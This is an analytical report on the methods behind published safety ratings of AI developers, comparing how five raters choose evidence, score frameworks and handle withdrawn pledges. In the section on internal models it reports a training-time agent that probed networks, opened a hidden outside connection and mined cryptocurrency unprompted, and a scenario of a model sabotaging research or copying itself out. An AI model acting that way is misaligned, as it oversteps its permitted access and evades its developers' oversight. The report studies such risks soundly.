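# Methodological choices in rating AI developers' safety practice

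## What a safety rating is made of

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published assessment, by an outside group called the rater, of how carefully the company identifies and controls the dangers of its AI models. A developer is a company that builds general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba. The first such ratings date from 2023. Raters have no power to inspect a company, so they work mostly from documents and turn what they read into a letter or a percentage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, expect several groups to use the results: regulators checking compliance with legal duties, investors judging exposure to risk, campaigners, and the developers themselves, who may care about their reputation with recruits and officials. Raters use very different methods, and the same company can score well in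 one rating and badly in another.

### What developers publish and what they keep internal

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have one. Most frameworks consist of if-then promises, in which the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for it, and specifies the safeguards it will apply if the model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds, a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR found capability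 thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks, and in eight of them conditions for halting a model's development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now covers some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

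Developers publish a system card, also called a model card, with a particular model. It reports the tests they ran on the model and the safeguards they added, whereas the framework contains promises about future models. Stelling and colleagues found that cards vary in depth even between models from the same company. Developers also publish research papers, rules for users, descriptions of how a model should behave, whistleblowing policies and sometimes system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

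Companies keep much of the information about their safety practice private. The Future of Life Institute does not grade spending on the protection of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run) because companies rarely disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the finished models. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlap with its training data, which makes a high test score hard to interpret.

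Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, and a company may have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that for each of their indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

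### The steps of a rating

The Future of Life Institute describes its work in four steps, and Wan and colleagues describe theirs in five. This report divides the work into seven decisions that every rater makes, sometimes without noticing: which developers to rate, which indicators to use, what evidence to gather, how to score it, how much weight to give each indicator, how to combine the scores, and what to publish. An indicator is one item on which the rater assesses developers.

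Suppose a rater compares two invented developers, Alder and Birch, and leaves out a third because its models are less capable. The rater picks three indicators: the quality of the safety framework, testing by outsiders before release, and protection of model weights. The evidence is whatever the two companies have made public by a cut-off date. The rater scores each indicator from 0 to 10 against written criteria (a rubric), averages the three scores with equal weight, and publishes the result as a ranking.

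| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 8 | 5 |
| Outside testing before release | 6 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 4 | nothing found |
| Average if silence counts as 0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Average if the rater leaves silence out | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Birch has published nothing about how it protects its weights. If the rater scores this item as zero, Birch's average is (5 + 9 + 0) / 3, or 4.7, which is below Alder's 6.0. If the rater averages only the indicators with evidence, Birch gets (5 + 9) / 2, or 7.0, and ranks above Alder. Any score above 4 on the missing item would put Birch ahead, so the ranking depends on a score that nobody outside Birch can observe. Other scoring decisions could also change the ranking. For example, with the missing item still scored as zero, tripling the weight of outside testing would put Birch ahead by 6.4 to 6.0.

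Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies a score of 0% on the security of model weights. Under their rules, a zero means only that they found no public document good enough to earn a point, so some of the 11 may protect their weights well.

### Five ratings

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the five main cases. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine companies on 37 indicators grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence, which FLI collected up to 3 June 2026, and graded each company in each domain. FLI then averaged their grades on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and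 an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Mistral came last with 0.33. The previous edition appeared on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), rates only safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents and gave grades out of 5. The newer method, which Stelling and colleagues describe, applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 frameworks and scores each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Anthropic leads with 34%, Cohere is last with 8%, and the median is 18%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. FLI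 dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, but the paper's scores are older, since they are based on a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. The site lists actions companies could take to make a catastrophe less likely, collects public information on whether they take them, and gives each company percentage scores by category and overall. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), which launched the current scorecard, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Another asked why the site had so many numbers, and Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information that a more cautious design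 would lose. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores describe the companies as they were then.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures openness, which is related to safety but distinct from it. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities run the index. Its third edition, from 2025, uses 100 indicators to give 13 companies a score out of 100. The indicators cover topics including training data sources, risk tests, safeguards and the effects of a model once people use it. A company earns credit for disclosing a fact, whether or not the fact is reassuring. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators between those two editions, which partly explains the fall.

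The study of the White House commitments was done once, not as a series. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and marking AI-generated images. Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators (83.3%) and Apple satisfied four. The average score was 53.3%.

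The five ratings are not independent of one another. FLI takes the indicators for its safety-framework domain from SaferAI, which also shares its evidence with FLI. For another domain, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The White House study models its method on the FMTI and shares two authors with the 2025 FMTI. When two of these ratings agree about a company, part of the agreement may come from shared material.

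### Validity and reliability

Every decision a rater makes can be judged on validity and reliability. A rating is valid to the extent that companies with higher scores run their models more safely. It is reliable to the extent that another competent rater using the same method and evidence would reach the same scores. A rating can be reliable without being valid. For example, two people who count the pages of a safety framework will agree, but page count is a poor guide to safety.

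Validity is the harder of the two to check, because nobody has an independent measure of how safe a company is. Raters can still look for ways a score might misrepresent a company's practice. Stelling and colleagues name several in their own method. Because they take frameworks at face value, a company scores too low if its framework leaves out careful practices it follows, and too high if it doesn't do what its framework says. They also check whether a framework contains a given element, but not how good that element is. A developer can therefore earn a high mark for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it before release.

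The White House study gives an example of the gap. The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. Only eight of the 16 companies make models that produce audio or images, and those eight averaged 83.9%. Most of the others received full credit even though they had no such content to mark.

Reliability is easier to measure, though few raters publish the figures. In the White House study, two people independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs before the whole team settled their differences, and they agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random, each saying yes about 53% of the time (the average final score), would agree on about half of the pairs. The scorers therefore covered about half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed on 117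 pairs, on average about seven of the 30 indicators for each company, which is more than the one indicator that separated OpenAI from Anthropic, just behind it, in the final scores.

The discussion that followed produced a single set of scores, but a different team might have settled the 117 disputes differently. SaferAI's researchers likewise reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained. Both groups publish their reasons for every score, so readers can at least dispute individual scores. FLI keeps its seven experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differed.

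The two tests help interpret disagreements between raters. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and FLI also ranks Google DeepMind higher. A few debatable judgements could produce a one-point lead, so SaferAI's scores are not a sound basis for concluding that Meta has the better framework. Such judgements are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap on AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater assessed. They read only the frameworks, where Meta's wording on risk modelling and monitoring is more explicit, while the other two raters also count things like safety research and model cards.

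## Rating a company, a document or a model

Before choosing indicators, a rater has to decide what to rate. It can rate the whole company, which trains models, answers to owners and lobbies governments. It can rate the company's safety framework, a single published text. Or it can rate one model, usually the flagship, together with the tests and safeguards in its system card. Quality can vary a lot between the three within one company. For example, a company can write a careful framework and then rush the tests on a particular release.

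Each choice suits a different reader. A company rating helps legislators, investors and job-seeking engineers judge how far to trust an organisation with models it has not built yet. A framework rating shows whether the company's promises would be adequate if it kept them, which regulators need to know where the law requires a framework. A model rating is most useful to a customer, such as a hospital that wants to know how thoroughly the developer tested the product it is about to buy.

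| Rating | What the evidence mainly describes |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The company, its framework and its flagship model |
| SaferAI | The framework |
| AI Lab Watch | The company's practices |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One flagship model |
| White House study | The company's practices, and its flagship model where an indicator concerns a model |

All five print the result next to a company's name, so readers can easily assume a score covers more than its evidence does. For example, IBM scored 95 on the FMTI, but its report was about one model, Granite 3.3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports behind the scores. The score may not apply to anything else IBM makes.

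### One grade from three kinds of evidence

FLI mixes ratings of companies, documents and models most thoroughly. Its governance domain covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections. Its safety-framework domain covers a document. Its risk-assessment domain mostly covers tests on one named model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each domain contributes a sixth of the overall grade.

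The average can hide differences that matter to particular readers. Meta finished fourth with 1.32, ahead of the Chinese developer Z.ai with 0.88. Meta earned a C- on frameworks, while Z.ai, which has not published a framework, earned a D-. On current harms, Z.ai earned a C- and Meta a D-. A regulator would care more about the frameworks grade, and a customer about the current harms grade. FLI publishes the domain grades, so both readers can find what they need.

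A single domain can mix ratings of models with ratings of companies. FLI says its current harms domain covers how models perform on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards hold up. Four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmark suites, but others cover lawsuits, data leaks and military contracts. Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four suites, so Meta's D- in this domain must rest on the other five indicators, which are largely about the company.

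There is a good case for collecting a company's safety framework, test reports and board structure, because each gives a partial view of the same organisation, and a company's structure may affect whether it keeps its promises. But this justifies averaging their ratings only for readers who want to judge the company rather than its model.

### Where a company ends

Rating a company requires deciding which people and legal entities belong to it. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and FLI holds it answerable for much of what Google does. FLI records under Google DeepMind's name that a trade association with Google as a member opposed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. Another industry group representing Google opposed California's Senate Bill 53. FLI's reviewers criticised the gap between the public warnings of Google DeepMind's chief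 executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's political conduct.

Counting Google's own lobbying seems right to me, because if Google weakens a safety law, the rules on Google DeepMind's models become looser, whatever Hassabis thinks of the law.

 The trade associations are weaker evidence, because a member may disagree with its association on a particular bill.

The lawsuits over Character.AI are a harder case. Character.AI is a chatbot company founded by former Google employees, whom Google later rehired. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued both companies, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. She called Google a "co-creator" because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled this suit and four others in 2026, so no verdict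 decided whether Google was a co-creator. FLI lists the suits among Google DeepMind's safety incidents, along with a 2026 suit over a death that a father blames on Gemini. Google disputes the father's account too, but Gemini is clearly Google's own product.

Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents the AI Pluralism Index (AIPI), which measures how much the people affected by AI can influence its aims, data, safeguards and use, rather than how safe it is. The index rates the "producer", which may be a company, a laboratory, a consortium or a public agency. To qualify, a producer must develop or maintain a general-purpose model or a widely available generative AI service, have at least one publicly identifiable system, and control releases, governance or the safeguards on deployment. The argument for rating producers is that a small number of organisations decide on data, objectives, default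 settings and safeguards, so a rating should attach to whoever makes those decisions.

Control is also a useful test for deciding which systems count in a company's safety rating. By this test, Gemini belongs in Google DeepMind's record, but Character.AI's chatbots belong there only if Google had a say in their design or safeguards, which the two sides disputed. Mushkani adds that a company-wide policy counts for all of a producer's systems only if its scope is explicit, and otherwise only for the systems it names. A rater could apply the same rule to Google's policies before crediting them to Google DeepMind.

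Without a stated rule for what counts as part of a company, a rater can treat the same affiliate inconsistently. FLI includes a $500 million Pentagon contract among Meta's military engagements, although the contractor was Scale AI, a data company that Meta backs. FLI's evidence also lists Scale AI as one of the outside organisations that tested Muse Spark before release. Meta named Scale AI when FLI asked companies for testers with no financial or governance ties to them. If Scale AI is close enough to Meta for its contracts to count as Meta's, its tests should not count as independent.

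When a company belongs to a large group, a rater must decide how much of the group to include. FLI rates Alibaba Cloud, which it treats as the developer of the Qwen models, but its evidence on military use concerns Alibaba as a whole. That evidence includes a company that Alibaba co-founded in 2015 with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, and their joint work on satellite navigation in 2019. Neither item clearly fits FLI's definition of the indicator, which is the supply or development of AI systems for military purposes. Alibaba also helped draft China's binding standard for labelling AI-generated content. A rater that counts the parent's military links against the cloud business should also count this work in its favour, as FLI does. FLI's sheet on incidents has a plainer attribution problem, because it prints survey answers under Alibaba Cloud, which FLI lists among the companies that did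 not return the survey.

A rating still needs to take some account of parent organizations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that sells ChatGPT, and the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices belongs to the Foundation. A rating that covered only the commercial company would miss that committee.

Ownership can also change between editions. SpaceX confirmed on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. In July FLI still rated xAI under its own name. Under company structure, FLI notes the sale and then repeats the history of xAI's charter, including that in May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form with a stated public purpose. FLI does not describe SpaceX's structure, although SpaceX's directors now have the final say over xAI. Keeping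 the name preserves the series of grades, but SpaceX is now the relevant company for this indicator.

### Which model is the flagship

Raters who use a model as evidence usually pick one per company. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues use the flagship, which they define as the model they judge "most salient and/or capable", guided by the company's public description of it. They borrowed the definition from earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues. They chose flagships because the White House commitments referred to companies' most advanced models, and because many companies build most of their AI products on the flagship or on versions of it. They acknowledge that the commitments may cover other models too.

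The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rates one flagship per company, but some entries in Stanford CRFM's list cover more than others. Amazon's entry is a single model, Nova Premier, while Google's is Gemini 2.5, a name shared by several models of different sizes. A disclosure about one of those models may not be true of the others, so a rater needs to specify which one it means.

FLI surveys companies about their most capable publicly deployed model. This is a stricter definition than the White House study's, but FLI does not use the same model for all its evidence on a company. For xAI, the evidence on dangerous-capability tests comes from Grok 4.1, the benchmark scores from Grok 4.3, and the evidence on privacy and watermarking from a page headed Grok 4.2. For Alibaba Cloud, FLI looked for test reports on Qwen 3.5 Max and took benchmark scores from a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max. Some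 mismatch is hard to avoid because outside groups run the benchmarks on whatever version they can get, but it means the combined grade may not describe any single product.

Rating a single model can also deny a company credit for work it did a few months earlier. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran two such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and none on its successor, Opus 4.7. A rating of Opus 4.7 alone would give no credit for the earlier trials, but a rating of Anthropic should give some, since repeating an expensive trial after a small upgrade might reveal little. FLI gives its panel both facts and leaves the decision to them.

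Some outside testing no longer follows individual releases. METR told OpenAI that it would not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because of limited capacity and partly because the two were already piloting a longer assessment. The pilot examines, at regular intervals, the risks of AI doing AI research and of humans losing control of AI. It could be more informative than a few weeks of testing one model, but an indicator tied to a named release has no obvious way to count it.

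One alternative is to rate every system and average the results, as Mushkani does for producers with several. Suppose an invented developer, Alder, has three systems that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the system at 0.3 is the most capable, the average makes Alder look safer than it is, and a flagship rule would give the more useful score of 0.3. If it is an old model that millions of people still use, the flagship rule gives 0.9 and hides the weak score. For severe risks, where one badly protected system can cause a disaster, the lowest score among the dangerous systems is more informative than the average or the flagship score.

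### Restricted and internal models

A company's most capable model may not be available to the public. By the time FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. FLI's evidence on Anthropic's capability tests is about Opus 4.7, a weaker model whose hacking ability Anthropic had experimented with reducing during training. In the existential safety domain, however, FLI cites Mythos as the strongest model anywhere and as a sign that Anthropic is driving the race to superintelligence. Anthropic's overall grade therefore draws on evidence about two different models.

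OpenAI may have been in a similar position. It previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 23 days after the cut-off, so it probably already had some version of the model when the panel received evidence on GPT-5.5.

Choosing the flagship from publicly released models is practical because they usually have the most documentation, and it suits customers, who cannot buy unreleased ones. But it leaves a serious gap in a rating of the company. Withholding a dangerous model may be a developer's most important safety decision of the year, and tests on the model it released instead reveal little about how well it made that decision.

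Internal use is even harder to assess. FLI limits its indicator on dangerous-capability tests to external deployments because companies disclose too little about internal ones. A panel cannot grade tests it knows nothing about, but some risks begin before release. OpenAI told FLI that a model with strong hacking skills, enough autonomy and a tendency to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company could plausibly do either while only staff were using it.

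Alibaba has reported a mild case of a model misbehaving before release. During a training run, an agent called ROME began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to. A firewall detected the activity before the research team did. Tests limited to released models would not cover a system still in training.

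FLI collects some evidence about internal use. A separate indicator, in the existential-safety domain, covers how companies monitor and control their models internally. FLI also asks companies in its survey whether outside testers finished before many teams in the company had the model for normal use. Meta answered that they had, and OpenAI answered that they finished afterwards. FLI recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad access begins. OpenAI nevertheless leads the risk-assessment domain, largely because of the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers, while Meta has a D+. That order may be reasonable for a customer choosing between released models, but the timing of the tests could matter more than their number to someone worried about what a model could do inside the company that built it.

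## Stated policy and observed conduct

Much of the evidence in safety ratings is about what companies have written that they will do, rather than what they did, such as whether outside testers finished before or after the company's own staff started using a model.

Raters can grade a company's promises, the processes it describes, its actions, or the outcomes. For example, a company might promise that outsiders will test every new model before release. It might also describe the process, including who chooses the testers, how long they get and who reads their report. It acts on the promise when it gives outsiders a particular model and they test it. The outcome is what happens afterwards, such as whether criminals use the model to break into computer networks. Readers care most about outcomes, but promises are the easiest to compare because companies publish them in similar documents.

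| Kind of evidence | Example in the AI Safety Index | Example in SaferAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Signing the EU's Code of Practice | A commitment to yearly outside audits |
| Described process | The contents of a whistleblowing policy | Rules for deciding whether to release a model |
| Action | Dangerous-capability tests on the flagship | None |
| Outcome | Deaths that families blame on a chatbot | None |

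The domains of the AI Safety Index cover promises, processes, actions and outcomes. The safety-frameworks domain consists of promises and processes. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells reviewers to look at tests that companies have carried out, not at commitments. FLI describes current harms as a domain of demonstrated outcomes, although the domain also includes watermarking, which is an action. The other three domains are mixed. Governance, for instance, includes both the text of a company's whistleblowing policy and how the company treated employees who spoke up.

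Five of FLI's nine companies have published frameworks, so readers can compare their grades for frameworks, which cover promises, with their grades for risk assessment, which covers testing. In July 2026 Anthropic, Meta and xAI did better on frameworks than on risk assessment, and OpenAI earned a C+ on both. Only Google DeepMind did better on risk assessment (C+) than on its framework (C). These differences are weak evidence because each is a single step on the grade scale. Still, Google DeepMind's grades are consistent with the view of Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, who told TIME in July 2025 that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies.

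SaferAI's 65 criteria cover only promises and processes, because its scorers read only frameworks, but the wording of the criteria can suggest otherwise. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, includes an item on whether the company has a management-level risk committee that meets regularly. A scorer can learn from a framework that the company claims to have such a committee, but not whether the committee actually meets. SaferAI's scoring scale has the same problem, since its upper levels describe how thorough a company's "implementation" appears.

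### Why SaferAI stopped reading everything else

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on frameworks, system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for dropping the system cards and papers.

The first is that a framework contains continuing commitments, while a card or paper may describe something a company did once. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2022 described open-ended red-teaming, where people search a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The practice does not appear in Anthropic's framework, and they could not tell whether it was still going on. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), another sheet with SaferAI's criteria, gives Anthropic 0% on this item. The item makes up a fifth of one of four equally weighted dimensions, so full marks would have added five points to Anthropic's total.

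Stelling and colleagues are right not to treat a 2022 paper as proof of what Anthropic does now. But a recent system card is better evidence of current practice than a promise to run tests, because it describes tests on a model that people are using.

Their second reason is fairness. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, and a rater who reads everything may favour large companies with many researchers. This bias is real, but removing it would also hide real differences in testing, since some companies publish more tests simply because they run more. The third reason is that system cards vary in depth, even between models from one company, which makes consistent scoring difficult. That is a good argument for leaving cards out of a rating of documents, but it is a reason to read them when rating conduct, since a company that tests one release thoroughly and the next hastily has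 behaved inconsistently in a way customers would want to know about.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they chose rigour over scope, which can overrate companies that don't follow through on their stated policies and underrate those that document little. They defend the underrating on the grounds that their criteria cover practices they think companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This argument supports scoring the document, but it doesn't justify treating Google DeepMind's 20% as a measure of how safely the company works.

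They have less of an answer to the overrating. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart. They add that ratings may themselves encourage companies to make strong promises to improve their reputations. This worry should increase given that, on 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five they regard as leading in model capabilities. G42, for example, gets 90% for promising yearly outside audits, against 75% for Anthropic. Smaller companies may have good ideas that the leaders should copy, but may also face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier for them to write an ambitious framework. And because SaferAI scores whether a process is present and not its quality, G42's 90% does not show how demanding its auditors will be.

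### How far the change explains the scores

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, while Meta and xAI scored higher. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported Anthropic's first score as 2.2 out of 5 (44%). TIME later gave Meta's first score as 14%. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had started with twice Meta's score, so it must have had about 28%.

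| | 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | The same, without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% | 16% |

SaferAI also changed how it treats companies' internal governance. Its first ratings left governance out, partly because good governance should already improve a company's other scores and might count twice. The newer method gives it a quarter of the total. The last column of the table averages the other three dimensions, which makes the comparison with 2024 a little fairer. For Google DeepMind, the average is (22 + 21 + 27) / 3, or 23%, so adding governance accounts for about three of the eight points it lost. Without its strong governance score of 49%, Anthropic would have fallen by about 15 points instead of 10.

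The meaning of the top score also changed, from strong risk management in 2024 to the highest possible standard now, so the same practice may earn a smaller share of the marks. SaferAI told TIME that a more detailed method explained some of the differences. Anthropic had also weakened its framework. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, it removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre.

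Reading fewer documents probably contributed to both falls. Dropping evidence seldom raises a score, and it lowers scores most for companies that publish a lot outside their frameworks, as these two do. But the published totals can't show how much it contributed. To find out, SaferAI would have to score the same companies twice on the same 65 criteria, once from their frameworks and once from everything they had published.

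xAI's rise is easier to explain. Campos told Chow that xAI had scored zero because it had published almost nothing on risk management, and that he hoped to raise the grade once it did. By July 2025 xAI had a draft framework and 18%. It could have earned all 18 points without changing anything in how it built or tested its models.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The new method also changed the order of the companies. In July 2025, OpenAI and Meta both passed Google DeepMind, taking second and third place. Meta was still one point ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' later paper, although AI Lab Watch, which looks at what companies do, had put it 15 points behind. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to the more explicit wording of its framework, but their scores by dimension don't quite fit that explanation.

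| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |
| Average | 21.25% | 20.25% |

The first three rows add up to 70 for each company, because Google DeepMind's lead on risk treatment equals Meta's combined leads on identification and analysis. Meta scores higher overall only because of governance, where both companies are below the median of 20%.

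In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 16% on governance and Meta scored 15%. Google DeepMind then issued a new version of its safety framework, which replaced the names of three internal councils that review safety decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues list this among the changes that lowered Google DeepMind's scores. If Google DeepMind had kept its 16% on governance, it would have averaged 21.5% and ranked just above Meta. The councils may have carried on exactly as before. Removing their names made Google DeepMind less accountable, which is a fair reason to lower its framework's score, but it is not evidence that the company became less safe than Meta.

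Rescoring may have affected the ratings more than companies' revisions to their frameworks did. Meta's score on risk identification was 33% in the July 2025 sheet and 23% in the later paper, although Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. A ten-point change in one dimension moves the average by two and a half points, more than twice Meta's lead.

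The choice to read only frameworks can't fully explain the reversal either, because FLI's reviewers also grade frameworks as a separate domain, and they prefer Google DeepMind's to Meta's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which FLI says included SaferAI's framework grades, gave both companies a D+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), from December, gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C and a C-. SaferAI's scorers take marks off for words like "may" and "if deemed necessary", which are common in Google DeepMind's framework, while FLI's reviewers can weigh such wording as they like. What FLI's reviewers know of a company's tests and research may also influence them, even when they are supposed to be grading its framework.

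### Two missing model cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Google had done something similar in March. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model so far, without the safety report it had pledged in the White House commitments to publish for major releases. A simplified six-page card followed about three weeks after the launch. Google had also promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covered the political reaction.

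Using SaferAI's method, Stelling and colleagues give xAI 75% and Google DeepMind 25% for public disclosure of risk information, partly because Google DeepMind's framework does not commit it to publishing system cards. Google made its promises to publish in other documents, so it received no credit for them. xAI got credit for a promise of openness soon after launching a flagship model without a system card. Campos called Google's lapse with Gemini 2.5 an "egregious failure" when he discussed the company's score with TIME, but the lapse could not have affected that score under SaferAI's published method.

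xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, note that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. A scorer who reads only the current framework will mark xAI down for vague thresholds but will not learn that xAI had released a model that exceeded the earlier ones.

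xAI's stated policy also looked strongest in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives it 57% for setting a risk tolerance, which is a stated limit on how much risk a company will accept. Meta scored 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. xAI deserved credit for being more specific than its competitors, because a specific limit lets outsiders notice when a company exceeds it. But that helps only if someone checks what the company does, which a rater who grades only the text leaves to others.

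### Promises that companies withdraw

A company can avoid violating its safety framework by changing the framework first. Anthropic dropped its commitment on insider threats just before releasing Claude 4, so it did not violate its framework. Campos called this a "very bad process". A rater could deal with such cases by judging each release against the framework in force a few months earlier, while the company was still developing the model.

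Pause commitments are the most important example. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. FLI's reviewers describe the replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One of them judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. Reviewers also found that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if competitors behave less carefully, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Meta had backslid too.

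The conditional approach had precedents. The previous version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's contribution to the total risk was small as a result. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little to the risk competitors' models already posed. The argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may lose its position without making the world much safer, because less careful companies will carry on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has made a version of this argument. But such clauses make each company's standard depend on everyone else's. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others may lower theirs without breaking any promise, so the standard for the whole industry can fall without anyone choosing that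 result.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause. FLI points out that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

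When a company withdraws a safety promise, the withdrawal is evidence about its conduct that a rating misses if it grades only the new policy text. Under that method, which is the simplest, Anthropic would lose points only on its pause commitment, and a company that gave up a promise would be treated the same as one that never made it. Outsiders can see whether a company will honour a pause commitment only when its models become dangerous enough to trigger it. If the company drops the commitment as that point approaches, the withdrawal is the best available evidence of how it would have behaved.

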